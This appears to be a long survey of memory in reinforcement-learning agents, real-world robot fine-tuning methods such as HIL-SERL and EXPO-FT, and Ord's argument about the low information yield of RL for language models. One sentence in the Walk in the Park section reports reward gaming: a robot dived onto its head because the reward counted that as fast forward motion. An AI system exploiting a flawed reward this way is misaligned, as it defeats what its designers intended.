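All seven memory modules in the study had a negative bias, even though the networks included a direct path around the module. To find out why, the team measured how much the agent's value estimate would change if a pixel in an earlier frame changed. Frames from the first two-thirds of the episode substantially influenced the estimate in every game and with every module, although only the latest frame matters in a fully visible game. These included frames with no useful information, such as those showing an almost empty board.

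Wang, He and colleagues call this value smearing, an error of credit assignment in which the network attributes future reward to past events that have no bearing on it. They suspect that the network overfits to the kinds of episode its current policy produces, in which certain early events happen to coincide with high returns. They also suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that smearing is one cause of the negative bias.

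Smearing matters most when something unusual happens. The team found that adding noise to a single past frame could change a trained recurrent agent's values and preferred action many steps later. Shuffling the first few observations of an episode had a similar effect. Each of those observations was normal, so the image-processing layers did not cause the change. A transformer was also vulnerable. For the warehouse robot, a moment of glare at shelf 2 might alter its choice at shelf 9. The experiments covered model-free agents trained from scratch. World models, which learn from prediction as well as reward, may behave differently.

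### Keeping a fact and replacing it

Most memory tests reward an agent for keeping a fact until the end of the episode, but in the real world many facts go out of date. If someone moves an item from shelf 4 to shelf 9, a robot that remembers the old location perfectly is worse off than one that has forgotten it.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends Bakker's T-maze to test this. In its Endless T-Maze, each junction leads into another corridor with a new signal that replaces the old one, and the agent has to take every turn correctly. The corridors either all have the same length or vary randomly up to a maximum.

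The comparison covered an LSTM, the transformer GTrXL and two structured memories. Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) stores past inputs as traces that fade exponentially with age. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) learns to strengthen or weaken parts of what it has stored. The table shows the share of episodes completed, averaged over ten training runs.

| Corridors | Length | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL |
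|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 10 | always 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 10 | always 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | random, up to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 3 | random, up to 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 10 | random, up to 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

FFM could carry a signal down one corridor of any length, and it could replace the signal nine times when the corridors were identical, but it failed at three corridors of random length. A likely reason is that in identical corridors the current signal is always the same age at the junction, so its trace has faded by the same amount and a fixed rule can read it. When lengths vary, the fading varies too, and traces of old signals interfere.

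An LSTM can delete the old signal outright. Its memory cells follow

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

where the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ depend on the current observation. When a new signal appears, the network can set $f_t$ near 0 and $i_t$ near 1, which replaces the contents whatever their age. A plain recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few of the follow-up tests. A GRU did better, and the LSTM adapted best to corridors longer than those in training. Shchendrigin and colleagues credit the separate forget gate, but a GRU's update gate can also overwrite a value completely, so the evidence for gates in general is stronger than the evidence for the LSTM's particular set.

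GTrXL's results provide little evidence of how well it updates its memory, because it did no better than guessing in a single corridor and evidently hadn't learned to retain the signal. In 2023, transformers trained with a different learning algorithm had retained such a signal for 1,500 steps. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute GTrXL's failure to the rare rewards, and it reached a perfect score in a grid task with more frequent rewards.

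On that grid task, where the agent has to remember the colour of one cube, FFM and SHM also scored perfectly, but the LSTM reached only 0.52. In harder versions, three cubes jump to new squares at random and the agent has to collect three colours in turn, so it must update part of its map and keep the rest. Every agent scored zero on these versions. The comparison included no agent that could see the colours throughout, so the zeros might reflect a lack of memory or the task being too hard to learn for other reasons.

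A memory can also fail because it runs for longer than it did in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained agents on tasks of 500 steps and then ran them for 4,000 steps with their weights fixed. Their own design, Recurrent Summary Memory, is a transformer that sees at most the last 32 steps plus a four-vector summary of everything before them. It rewrites the summary every 32 steps. The table shows doors opened per 500 steps in a task where the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door.

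| Memory | First 500 steps | Last 500 of 4,000, same room | After the room changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformer that adds a new summary every 32 steps | 29.6 | 10.6 | 0.5 |

The four memories performed almost the same at the length used in training. Beyond that length, the agents whose stored record kept growing fell behind, partly because they had never been trained on such long histories. When the room changed, old information hurt performance, and even the best agent recovered in only about a third of the new rooms.

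Wang, Xue and colleagues also tried adding each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it. On a maze that the agent solved repeatedly, this variant reached 5.0 goals in the last 500 steps, compared with 26.6 for the original, because its summary drifted steadily in one direction. The maze is a poor test of the GRU, however, because the GRU reached 19.1 goals and a transformer with no memory beyond its last 32 steps reached 19.2.

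### Recurrent networks that nobody trained

Wang, He and Jin, two of whom also worked on POPGym Arcade, ran a more drastic test of what a trained memory contributes by giving a GRU and a linear recurrent unit (LRU) random weights and never changing them. The idea comes from reservoir computing, a method from around 2001 in which a fixed random network turns an input sequence into a rich set of signals and training adjusts only the part that reads them.

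Training still adjusts the agent's layers before and after the recurrent unit, including the network that processes images. With an LRU as the recurrent unit, these layers contain 331,778 of the agent's 858,114 weights.

A random memory can work because each entry of an LRU's state fades at its own rate. Recent and old inputs therefore leave different patterns across the entries, and a network can learn to tell them apart. Training the unit can move its rates closer to 1, while a frozen unit's rates stay fixed.

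This probably explains the results of a recall test in which the agent sees one bit and has to report it after a delay. The trained LRU was always right at delays of up to 512 steps (51 seconds for the warehouse robot), and the frozen LRU at delays of up to 256 steps (26 seconds). The trained and frozen GRUs were both always right at delays of up to 128 steps.

On 18 settings from POPGym, the frozen LRU's average return was 0.464 and the trained LRU's was 0.458, while the frozen GRU reached only 88.7% of the trained GRU's return. On simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities, the frozen LRU reached 95% of its trained version's return and the frozen GRU reached 92%. On four image-based games from POPGym Arcade, the frozen LRU scored 0.694 and the trained LRU scored 0.624 over five training runs.

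In six of the 18 POPGym settings, no LRU or GRU clearly beat a network with no memory, and in a card-guessing game all five agents scored about 0.50 at every difficulty. Such settings are no test of whether training a memory matters. The frozen LRU's small lead in the average also depends on one setting of a task in which the agent has to keep recalling the first thing it saw. There the frozen LRU scored −0.18 and the trained one −0.50, both poor results for a memory. Without that setting, the trained LRU would be slightly ahead. The two are best treated as about equal, which is still surprising given that the frozen memory received no training.

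Training the layers that follow the recurrent unit mattered more than training the unit itself. An agent whose random memory already contains the information it needs still has to learn to use it. When Wang, He and Jin froze the later layers too, the LRU agent's return fell from 0.464 to 0.392.

Counting tasks are the most likely exception. Wang, He and Jin mention a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed on three tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence. Counting requires giving old and recent events equal weight, which a fading memory doesn't do. Wang, He and Jin's own results don't settle the question, because they excluded POPGym's card-counting task over software bugs. But they included an image-based version, on which all four recurrent agents reached similar levels after unsteady training.

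### Why many robot policies act on the current image

In robotics, a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Most VLAs have no memory and use only the current images, as if these revealed the whole state. *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a policy, told to press a series of buttons, presses the red one and then presses it again because it has no record of the first press.

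One reason for leaving out past images is the computation they require. A typical image encoder turns one picture into 256 tokens, the units that a transformer processes. If the warehouse robot kept one picture per second for a five-minute order, its policy would have to process 76,800 tokens for every decision. Another reason is that most tests did not penalise policies for leaving them out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RMBench* that most manipulation benchmarks consist of tasks in which the current image is enough to choose the right action.

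RMBench classifies tasks by the smallest number of past observations that a perfect policy must retain. Returning a block to the pad it came from requires one. Finding the right order of several blocks by trial and error requires several, because the robot has to remember which orders have failed. The benchmark has five tasks that require one past observation and four that require several, all for a simulated robot with two arms.

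Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task and not from reward, so the results concern memory in imitation learning. The pretrained policy Pi0.5, which has no long-term memory, succeeded in 10.4% of attempts. MemoryVLA, which stores compressed past observations, succeeded in 19.4%, and the team's own policy, Mem-0, in 42.0%.

Mem-0 has three memories: the image from the start of the current subtask, a short window of recent images, and a list of completed subtasks with a picture of how each one ended. A separate classifier decides when a subtask is finished. Some of Mem-0's lead over MemoryVLA and Pi0.5 comes from training on labels that mark where subtasks end, which those two didn't use. MemER, another policy with memory, did use them but succeeded only 8.7% of the time.

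Chen and colleagues removed the memories one at a time. On the simpler tasks, deleting the starting image cut the success rate from 52.8% to 26.8%. On the harder ones, deleting the list of completed subtasks cut it from 28.5% to 4.8%. But in a task where the robot covers blocks with lids and then uncovers them in a set order, deleting the starting image raised success from 68% to 92%. The list already contained the information the robot needed, and the old image seems to have distracted it from lids that had since moved.

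The biggest improvement on the harder tasks came from telling Mem-0 exactly when each subtask ended, not from memory storage. With these signals from the simulator, its success rate rose from 28.5% to 45.3%, a gain of almost 17 points, while its lead over MemoryVLA on the same tasks was only nine points. On a task with buttons that barely move when pressed, every policy scored zero without the signals, and Mem-0 reached 14% with them.

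### Higher scores and their limits

The RoboMME benchmark has 16 tasks covering counting, hidden objects, references to earlier events and imitation. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that retrieves past frames that look relevant to the task and condenses the history into one token that tracks progress. The paper reports a success rate of 49.2% on RoboMME. Pi0.5 without memory reached 17.9%, and the benchmark's own memory baseline, which gives the policy evenly spaced past frames, had reached 44.5%.

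The gains from the two kinds of memory weren't simply additive. On the counting tasks, the progress token combined with evenly spaced frames scored slightly higher than the complete system, 72.2% against 70.8%. On a real robot, the complete system averaged 62.5% over four tasks, compared with 37.5% for evenly spaced frames. It was very good at repeating an action a set number of times. In a shell game, where the robot has to follow an object under cups that change places three times, it succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 53% for evenly spaced frames. Following a swap means updating a fact about one cup while keeping the facts about the others, much like the cube task on which every agent had scored zero.

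Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, built a benchmark of 15 tasks called HIDE and found that the underlying policy can matter more than its memory. Their policy, SEEK, which combines recent context, a retrieved older scene and a counter for the current stage, succeeded 62.9% of the time. RVT2, which has no long-term memory, reached 42.9%, while two vision-language-action policies with memory reached only about 18%. In the cleanest comparison, adding a memory bank to SAM2Act raised its success rate from 42.7% to 51.2%.

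| Test | Best policy without long-term memory | Strongest rival with memory | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBench | 10.4% | 19.4% | 42.0% |
| RoboMME | 17.9% | 44.5% | 49.2% |
| HIDE | 42.9% | 51.2% | 62.9% |
| HeLM's five real-robot tasks | 0% | 29.3% | 81.3% |

Each row comes from the team that designed the winning policy, and in every row except RoboMME the same team also designed the tasks.

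HeLM stores its memory as text. A vision-language model detects events from a list, such as "pressed red button", and writes a note for each one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out the next command. In the table, a trial counts as a success only if the robot completes every step in the right order and then stops. The 29.3% success rate is for a variant that stored pictures of the events instead of notes.

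In a separate simulated test, the notes raised success from 10.0% to 45.8% on six tasks that require keeping track of progress, but left the score about the same on four other tasks. On the real robot, 64% of HeLM's failures came from detecting events wrongly, and it had no way to correct a false note afterwards. Reward machines have the same weakness.

### Choosing a memory

Given these findings, it makes sense for someone building the warehouse robot to train a simulated agent that receives the hidden facts directly, such as the list of checked shelves and the stage of the order, before comparing memory modules. If that agent also fails, a better memory won't fix the problem, and the effort belongs in exploration, perception or grasping. If it succeeds, its score is the target for agents with memory. Running the agent with memory on the same fully informed version then shows how much the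 module itself lowers the score.

A small GRU or LSTM is a sensible starting point, and a frozen LRU is a quick check on it. If the frozen and trained versions score similarly, the recurrent unit is probably not what limits the agent, and the layers that read its output are the first place to look.

Beyond that, the choice of memory depends on what the robot must remember. An instruction that appears once can be kept as an image or a line of text. The stage of an order is a count, which a state machine can track exactly if the robot can detect when a stage ends. The RMBench results suggest putting more effort into that detector than into the memory store. The location of an item that people move around needs a memory that can overwrite old information, so gates or a rewritten summary are safer than traces that only fade. Adding every kind of memory at once is risky, because redundant memory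 lowered the score in several cases in the robot experiments.

The test runs should include a fact that changes, a corrupted camera frame and far more steps than the training episodes. Even 4,000 steps cover less than seven minutes of the warehouse robot's work, and an eight-hour shift takes 288,000. Clearing the memory after every order avoids most of the problem, but the robot then forgets where a colleague put the item an hour earlier.

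## Fine-tuning pretrained models, 2022 to 2026

A memory module doesn't help a robot much if the robot can't get enough practice. When no simulator is good enough, the robot has to practice in the real world, and until about 2022 many researchers thought this would take too long even for walking. Robots have since learned to walk in 20 minutes and to do precise assembly work in an hour or two. The newest systems start from a large pretrained model and use reinforcement learning to make it reliable at one task. AI companies train their leading language models in the same two stages, but they can collect samples much more easily.

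### Learning from scratch on hardware

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, taught a small four-legged robot to walk using only its own real-world experience. RMA had controlled the same model of robot after training for 1.2 billion simulated steps. The robot set target positions for its 12 joints 20 times a second and learned from fewer than 20,000 samples, or about 17 minutes of movement. After five minutes it was inching forward, after ten it took large steps but kept losing its balance, and after fifteen it walked more cautiously and stayed up. It learned to walk in all four runs on foam tiles, and also on a mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

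The algorithm was an existing off-policy method with a replay ratio of 20 and a normalised critic, much like the agents that had done well in simulated control. A laptop made all 20 updates in the twentieth of a second between actions, so the robot never had to wait. This required efficient code, and the best version Smith and colleagues wrote in a second software library could keep up with only 7.5 actions a second.

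The comparison with RMA favors the newer method, because each of its policies learned one surface while RMA's single policy handled many. Smith and colleagues also tuned their settings in simulation, reused a fall-recovery policy from an earlier project, and limited each joint to a small range around a standing pose. In simulation, the robot made no progress without that limit. An early version of the reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's body, and the robot dived onto its head, which counted as moving forward fast.

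Engineers often smooth a robot's joint commands to avoid jerky movement. In simulation, this smoothing slowed learning, probably because each smoothed command depended on earlier actions that the policy couldn't see.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a predecessor of DreamerV3 on four real robots, using the same training settings for all four and no simulator. The four-legged robot started on its back and had no ready-made policy for getting up. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after an hour. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. A plain model-free agent learned only to roll over in an hour. But Smith and colleagues' agent used an improved version of that model-free algorithm, so the gap is weak evidence about world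 models in general.

The robot arms had a harder task, because they worked from camera images and received few rewards. One arm moved balls between two bins. It received a reward of 1 for grasping a ball, −1 for dropping it in the same bin and 10 for dropping it in the other. After eight hours, or about 58,000 samples, it moved 2.5 balls a minute, which Wu and colleagues describe as close to the speed of a person steering the arm with a joystick. Two model-free agents learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back in the same bin.

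A second arm trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when sunrise cast strong light across the scene. The arm recovered after about five more hours of learning, whereas a policy frozen after training could not have recovered. The fourth robot was a small wheeled cylinder that looked the same from front and back, so it had to infer its heading from earlier images. After two hours of training, it could reach a goal, and a model-free agent did about as well.

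### Demonstrations and corrections

Random exploration is a poor way to learn to push a memory card into a slot, because almost every random movement fails and some break the card. In HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, a person guides the exploration. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

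1. An operator steers the robot with a 3D mouse and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A classifier learns from these to recognise when the task is complete, and its verdict supplies the reward.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the whole task.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads into trouble, the operator takes over for a few moments and then hands control back. These corrections become rarer as the policy improves.
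4. Each update draws half its samples from the demonstrations and corrections, and half from a store of everything the robot has done since training began.

The table compares the result with a policy that simply imitated the same amount of human data.

| Task | Robot training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per cycle, imitation | Time per cycle, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
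| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |

The discount factor makes earlier rewards worth more, so the agent has an incentive to work faster than its teacher, whereas an imitator copies the teacher's pace.

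Corrections can also destabilize training. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly guiding the robot all the way to success, because the critic then learns high values for states from which only the operator could have finished the task.

The system also assembled a complete IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation learning. People divided the task into three parts, trained a separate policy for each (4.75 hours in total), and wrote scripts for the movements in between. Each policy could try its part twice.

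Later systems still rely on people in this way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) aims to make better use of human corrections. Its training starts with 20 demonstrations per task and continues with an operator using a 3D mouse.

### A small learner on top of a large model

HIL-SERL's policy starts with an image network that can already recognise objects, but the policy has no pretraining in moving an arm. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has learned this from demonstrations of many tasks. These data sets span tens of thousands of hours, according to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026). VLAs can often do most of a task but have trouble with the last millimetre, where they pause, back off and try again.

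VLAs are difficult to train directly with reinforcement learning. They have billions of weights, so updates are slow. Many also produce an action by refining random noise in several rounds, and passing a critic's error signal back through every round takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

*RL Token*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, leaves the VLA unchanged during reinforcement learning. Beforehand, a small added network learns to compress the VLA's internal description of the scene into one vector, the RL token. A second network has to rebuild the description from this vector, which forces the vector to keep the important information. A small policy then receives the vector, the robot's own joint readings and the VLA's proposed action $\tilde a$. It learns to output an action $a$ that minimises

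$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ stands for the vector and the joint readings. The first term favours actions that the critic values, and the second penalises straying from the VLA's proposal. When Xu and colleagues removed the second term, performance fell more than with any other change they tried.

Both the VLA and the small policy output action chunks, short sequences of actions that the robot carries out before it observes again. The robot acts 50 times a second, and each chunk from the small policy covers a fifth of a second. The difficult part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, which is 250 to 1,000 steps but only 25 to 100 chunks, so the final reward has to be propagated back through far fewer decisions. Two methods that choose single actions, one of them HIL-SERL, failed to learn to plug in an Ethernet cable.

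Success on the hardest part of driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA was already good at plugging in the cable, but it became faster. Half of the learned insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The policy had learned to press and wiggle the connector into place, which none of the demonstrations showed.

Each task required between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting one to ten hours of demonstrations and the time spent putting things back between attempts. On the Ethernet task, collecting five minutes of data took about 40 minutes. A person also marked each attempt as a success or failure, and decided during training when the small policy should take over from the VLA.

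### How EXPO-FT works

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, also combine a VLA with a small policy, but they keep training the VLA. They first fine-tune the VLA Pi0.5 on demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time or more. Then, at each decision:

1. The VLA proposes eight action chunks. They differ because each starts from different random noise.
2. A small network, the edit policy, adds a correction to each chunk. A fixed limit keeps the corrections small, so every edited chunk stays close to something the VLA would do.
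3. A critic estimates the value of all 16 chunks, the eight originals and the eight edited versions.
4. The robot carries out the first four or eight actions of the chunk with the highest value, at ten actions a second, and then decides again.

If $a_i$ is a proposed chunk and $\hat a_i$ its correction, the choice is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\, Q(s,a), \qquad a \in \{a_1,\ldots,a_8,\; a_1+\hat a_1,\ldots,a_8+\hat a_8\}$$

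Choosing among several proposals helps even without the corrections. If each proposal had an independent one-in-three chance of being good enough, at least one of eight would be good enough 96% of the time, and the critic would only have to select it. The corrections matter when none of the proposals is precise enough. DSRL, which can only steer the VLA towards actions it would already produce, averaged 19 successes in 30 on four tasks.

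The critic uses temporal-difference learning and treats a chunk like an option of fixed length, so one update carries credit back across up to eight steps. A 3,000-step warehouse order would take 375 decisions, one per chunk. To limit overestimation, the system keeps ten critics and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random. The edit policy learns corrections that raise the critic's estimate.

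The VLA receives no error signal from the critic and keeps learning by imitation, as it did in pretraining. Its examples can now include chunks the critic chose and corrections a person made, so its proposals should improve too. When Dong and colleagues froze the VLA, the system failed to reach 30 successes in 30 attempts within the same amount of practice.

The full system succeeded in all 30 test trials on each of eight tasks, after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, or roughly 11,000 samples. The table shows how the VLA performed when trained on the demonstrations alone, and what the success detector checked during training.

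| Task | Robot data | Demonstrations | VLA before reinforcement learning | What the success detector checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a toy egg in a pan | 18 min | 25 | 16 of 30 | yolk-coloured pixels inside the pan |
| Hang the first light bulb on a nail | 18 min | 40 | 23 of 30 | height of the bulb, gripper open |
| Hang the second bulb | 35 min | 30 | 21 of 30 | height of the bulb, gripper open |
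| Plug in the lights | 16 min | 25 | 23 of 30 | whether the lights come on |
| Scoop sweets into a container | 20 min | 20 | 22 of 30 | sweet-coloured pixels in two places |
| Pick up a cube | 14 min | 10 | 22 of 30 | height of the gripper, gripper partly closed |
| Put a flower in a bottle | 14 min | 25 | 14 of 30 | no stem visible below the bottle's mouth |
| Pocket a pool ball | 18 min | 30 | 23 of 30 | positions of both balls, no contact between cue and black ball |

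Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 90%, but all 240 trials together suggest an average above 98% under the test conditions.

HIL-SERL, which had reached 100% success on its own tasks, averaged only 5.5 successes in 30 attempts on four of these tasks. It had much less practice than in its original tests, and the objects started in a wider range of positions. With more samples, it succeeded in 27 of 30 attempts on the cube but only 13 of 30 on the pool shot. The VLA had already been trained on many different scenes, which probably explains why varied starting positions affected it less.

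### What the 19 minutes leave out

The largest item missing from the 19.1 minutes is pretraining, which used 10,000 hours of demonstrations, over 31,000 times as long. But many tasks can share one pretrained model, and EXPO-FT also reached 30 successes in 30 trials, though more slowly, when it started from a VLA with random weights. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce the practice needed for these tasks without being essential. The researchers ran such variations on only one or two of the easier-to-reset tasks, so this may not hold for the light bulbs or the pool shot.

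The eight tasks also took 205 demonstrations, about 26 each. During training, an operator corrected the robot, often at first and then less and less. Dong and colleagues tried halving the corrections and then removing them. In both cases the robot still reached 30 successes in 30 trials but needed substantially more practice, so operator time and robot time can partly replace each other.

For several tasks, including the light bulbs and the pool shot, a person put the objects back between episodes. The 19.1 minutes of online robot data don't include this work, which Dong and colleagues call a burden for anyone who wants to use the method on a larger scale.

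Finally, someone had to write a success detector for each task. The detectors were right more than 95% of the time, but they are specific to the scene. For example, one that counts sweet-coloured pixels would need rewriting for white rice in a white bowl. Reward machines similarly require reliable event detection.

| System | Robot data per task | Demonstrations per task | Corrections during training | Source of reward |
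|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Walk in the Park* | 17 minutes | none | none | formula based on speed |
| *DayDreamer*, walking | 1 hour | none | none | formula with five stages |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 2.5 hours | 20 to 30 | yes, on most tasks | trained classifier |
| *RL Token* | 15 minutes to 5 hours | 1 to 10 hours | optional | a person's verdict |
| *EXPO-FT* | 14 to 35 minutes | 10 to 40 | yes | hand-written detector |

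The two walking robots needed no demonstrations partly because they received a reward at every step. In the assembly and handling tasks, robots received the main reward only at the end, and every system in the table for these tasks except the arms in *DayDreamer* relied on a person to show the robot how to earn it. The *DayDreamer* arms earned a partial reward for each grasp and practised for eight to ten hours.

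### Reacting while the large model computes

The world changes while a vision-language-action (VLA) model computes its action. The action is therefore based on an old image, and the current state is partly hidden, as in the combined tests that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran in 2020.

*Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, September 2026), from the EXPO-FT team, presents a version of EXPO-FT for moving objects, tested at 30 actions a second. Because the VLA is slow, it starts computing its next proposals while the robot is still carrying out the current chunk, taking into account the actions the robot is already committed to. When the new chunk is due, a small edit policy that runs almost instantly uses the latest image to correct the proposals, and the critic chooses the best of 64.

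The four tasks were balancing a ball on a plate, picking a block off a turning plate, taking an object from another robot's moving arm, and kicking a ball past a moving defender. The researchers allowed at most ten minutes of robot data per task and made no corrections themselves. The average success rate rose from 42% to 97%. EXPO-FT combined with an existing technique for hiding the delay reached 83%, so the last-moment corrections account for about 14 points of the improvement.

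On two of the tasks, the critic and the edit policy also received measurements from the success detector, such as the ball's position and velocity. A single image doesn't show velocity, so a person solved this part of the hidden-state problem by hand. For ball balancing, the policy received three frames taken at different times.

None of these systems has a long-term memory, and the tasks hardly need one. Pi0.5, the VLA that EXPO-FT builds on, mostly failed RMBench's memory tasks, and more practice can't teach a policy to act on a fact it has no way to store. EXPO-FT could plausibly teach the warehouse robot to scan an item or pack a box, with perhaps 20 minutes of practice per skill. To find the item, the robot would still need a memory module or a separate program to keep track of which shelves it has checked.

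### One bit per answer

Language models also learn in two stages. In pretraining, the model reads enormous amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, it writes an answer or uses software tools to do a task, and a program checks the result. Each token it writes is an action, and the whole attempt is an episode. The transcript so far is the history, which a transformer can access directly if it fits in the context window.

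Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little to learn from. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, learning whether it succeeded provides

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is at most 1, when $p$ is one half. At a 90% success rate it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, so improving a model that is already good yields even less per attempt.

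In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, and Ord estimates that a token then provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single grade, which works out to 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that each attempt would take a million tokens. Overall, he estimated that models learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

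Ord listed several reasons for caution. The figure is an upper limit on what a model can learn, and a model may fall short of it in either kind of training. Partial credit can convey more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, because knowing whether an answer is right is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is not. He suspected that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so that models improve greatly on the tasks they are trained on and little on others.

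*RL Token* used 400 to 1,000 attempts per robot task, so its success labels provided at most 1,000 bits per task. That was enough to make the robot much faster and more reliable, because the pretrained vision-language-action model already produced roughly the right actions and the reward only had to select among small variations. Some tasks also used human corrections, which carry far more information than a success label.

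An episode contains more information than its final score. A failed program prints an error message, and a failed search returns the wrong page. Most reinforcement learning methods for language models reward or penalise whole attempts and don't learn directly from this information. GEPA, a method that Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025, does use it. It gives a language model the full record of several attempts, including written feedback, and has the model identify what went wrong and rewrite the instructions for the next round. It keeps the versions that do best on different examples and builds on them. On average it outperformed GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. But GEPA changes only the instructions, not the model's weights, so whatever it learns has to fit into a prompt.

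### Does a low yield flatten the curve?

Ord's follow-up paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, used OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning model o1 on a mathematics competition to compare the gains from more training and from longer reasoning. Multiplying the computation used for reinforcement learning by 100 raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Matching the second gain through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take about 10,000 times as much training computation.

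The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training computation because companies started with so little of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in late 2025 that there was room for one or two more jumps, and that further gains would mostly come from longer and more expensive answers.

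The information argument supports this forecast less than it may seem to. Suppose a model's score rises with the logarithm of computation $C$, and reinforcement learning extracts $k$ times less from each unit:

$$\text{score} = a + b\log\frac{C}{k} = (a - b\log k) + b\log C$$

The factor $k$ shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope $b$, so each further tenfold increase in computation brings the same gain, however large $k$ is. The curve would flatten only if the yield kept falling as training continued.

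The same computation allows fewer training steps if answers get longer. During the training of DeepSeek's R1 model, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to training steps, total computation grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times the steps. This would halve the slope, which explains only part of the gap that Ord found. A developer could also limit the length of answers.

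Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, responded to Ord's scaling estimate in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve a score, but considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the figure relies on slopes estimated from a few points. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison at much smaller scale, one algorithm gained more than twice as much as another from each increase in computation.

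Epoch AI also estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one model used about 43 million tokens to answer 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems correctly. In December, a newer model needed about 5 million tokens to match that score, at roughly a third of the cost.

Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3, largely through better and more varied practice tasks. OpenAI had little reason to economise on those early models, because reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of the total training cost. Epoch AI gives no measurements of efficiency for newer models, so Ord could still be right about the returns. The reply also doesn't address the one-bit argument.

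### Why language models can afford the samples

A model learning to fix software bugs practises in a copy of the project. After each attempt, an automatic test suite grades the result, and the training program replaces the copy with a new one. This reset is exact, quick and automatic. The program can also start many attempts from the same point and compare them, which helps show whether a success was due to a good decision or an easy task.

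A language model can also make many attempts at once. At 50 tokens a second, a million-token attempt takes about five and a half hours, and 10,000 copies of the model running in parallel produce 10,000 marks in that time. The warehouse robot would need 35 days of non-stop driving to complete 10,000 orders. Getting little information from each attempt therefore mainly means more computation for a language model, whereas for a robot it also means more time, wear and supervision.

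Pretraining addresses the other source of sample inefficiency, the search for a first reward. A model that already solves some of its training tasks gets useful feedback from the start, and its developers can choose tasks that it solves about half the time, where each result is most informative.

These advantages depend on the task. A program can copy a software project or a mathematics problem, but it can't copy a company's customers or cells growing in a laboratory. An agent learning to run month-long projects would receive one score per project, at the end of the month. Running more projects in parallel would produce more scores, but the first would still take a month to arrive.
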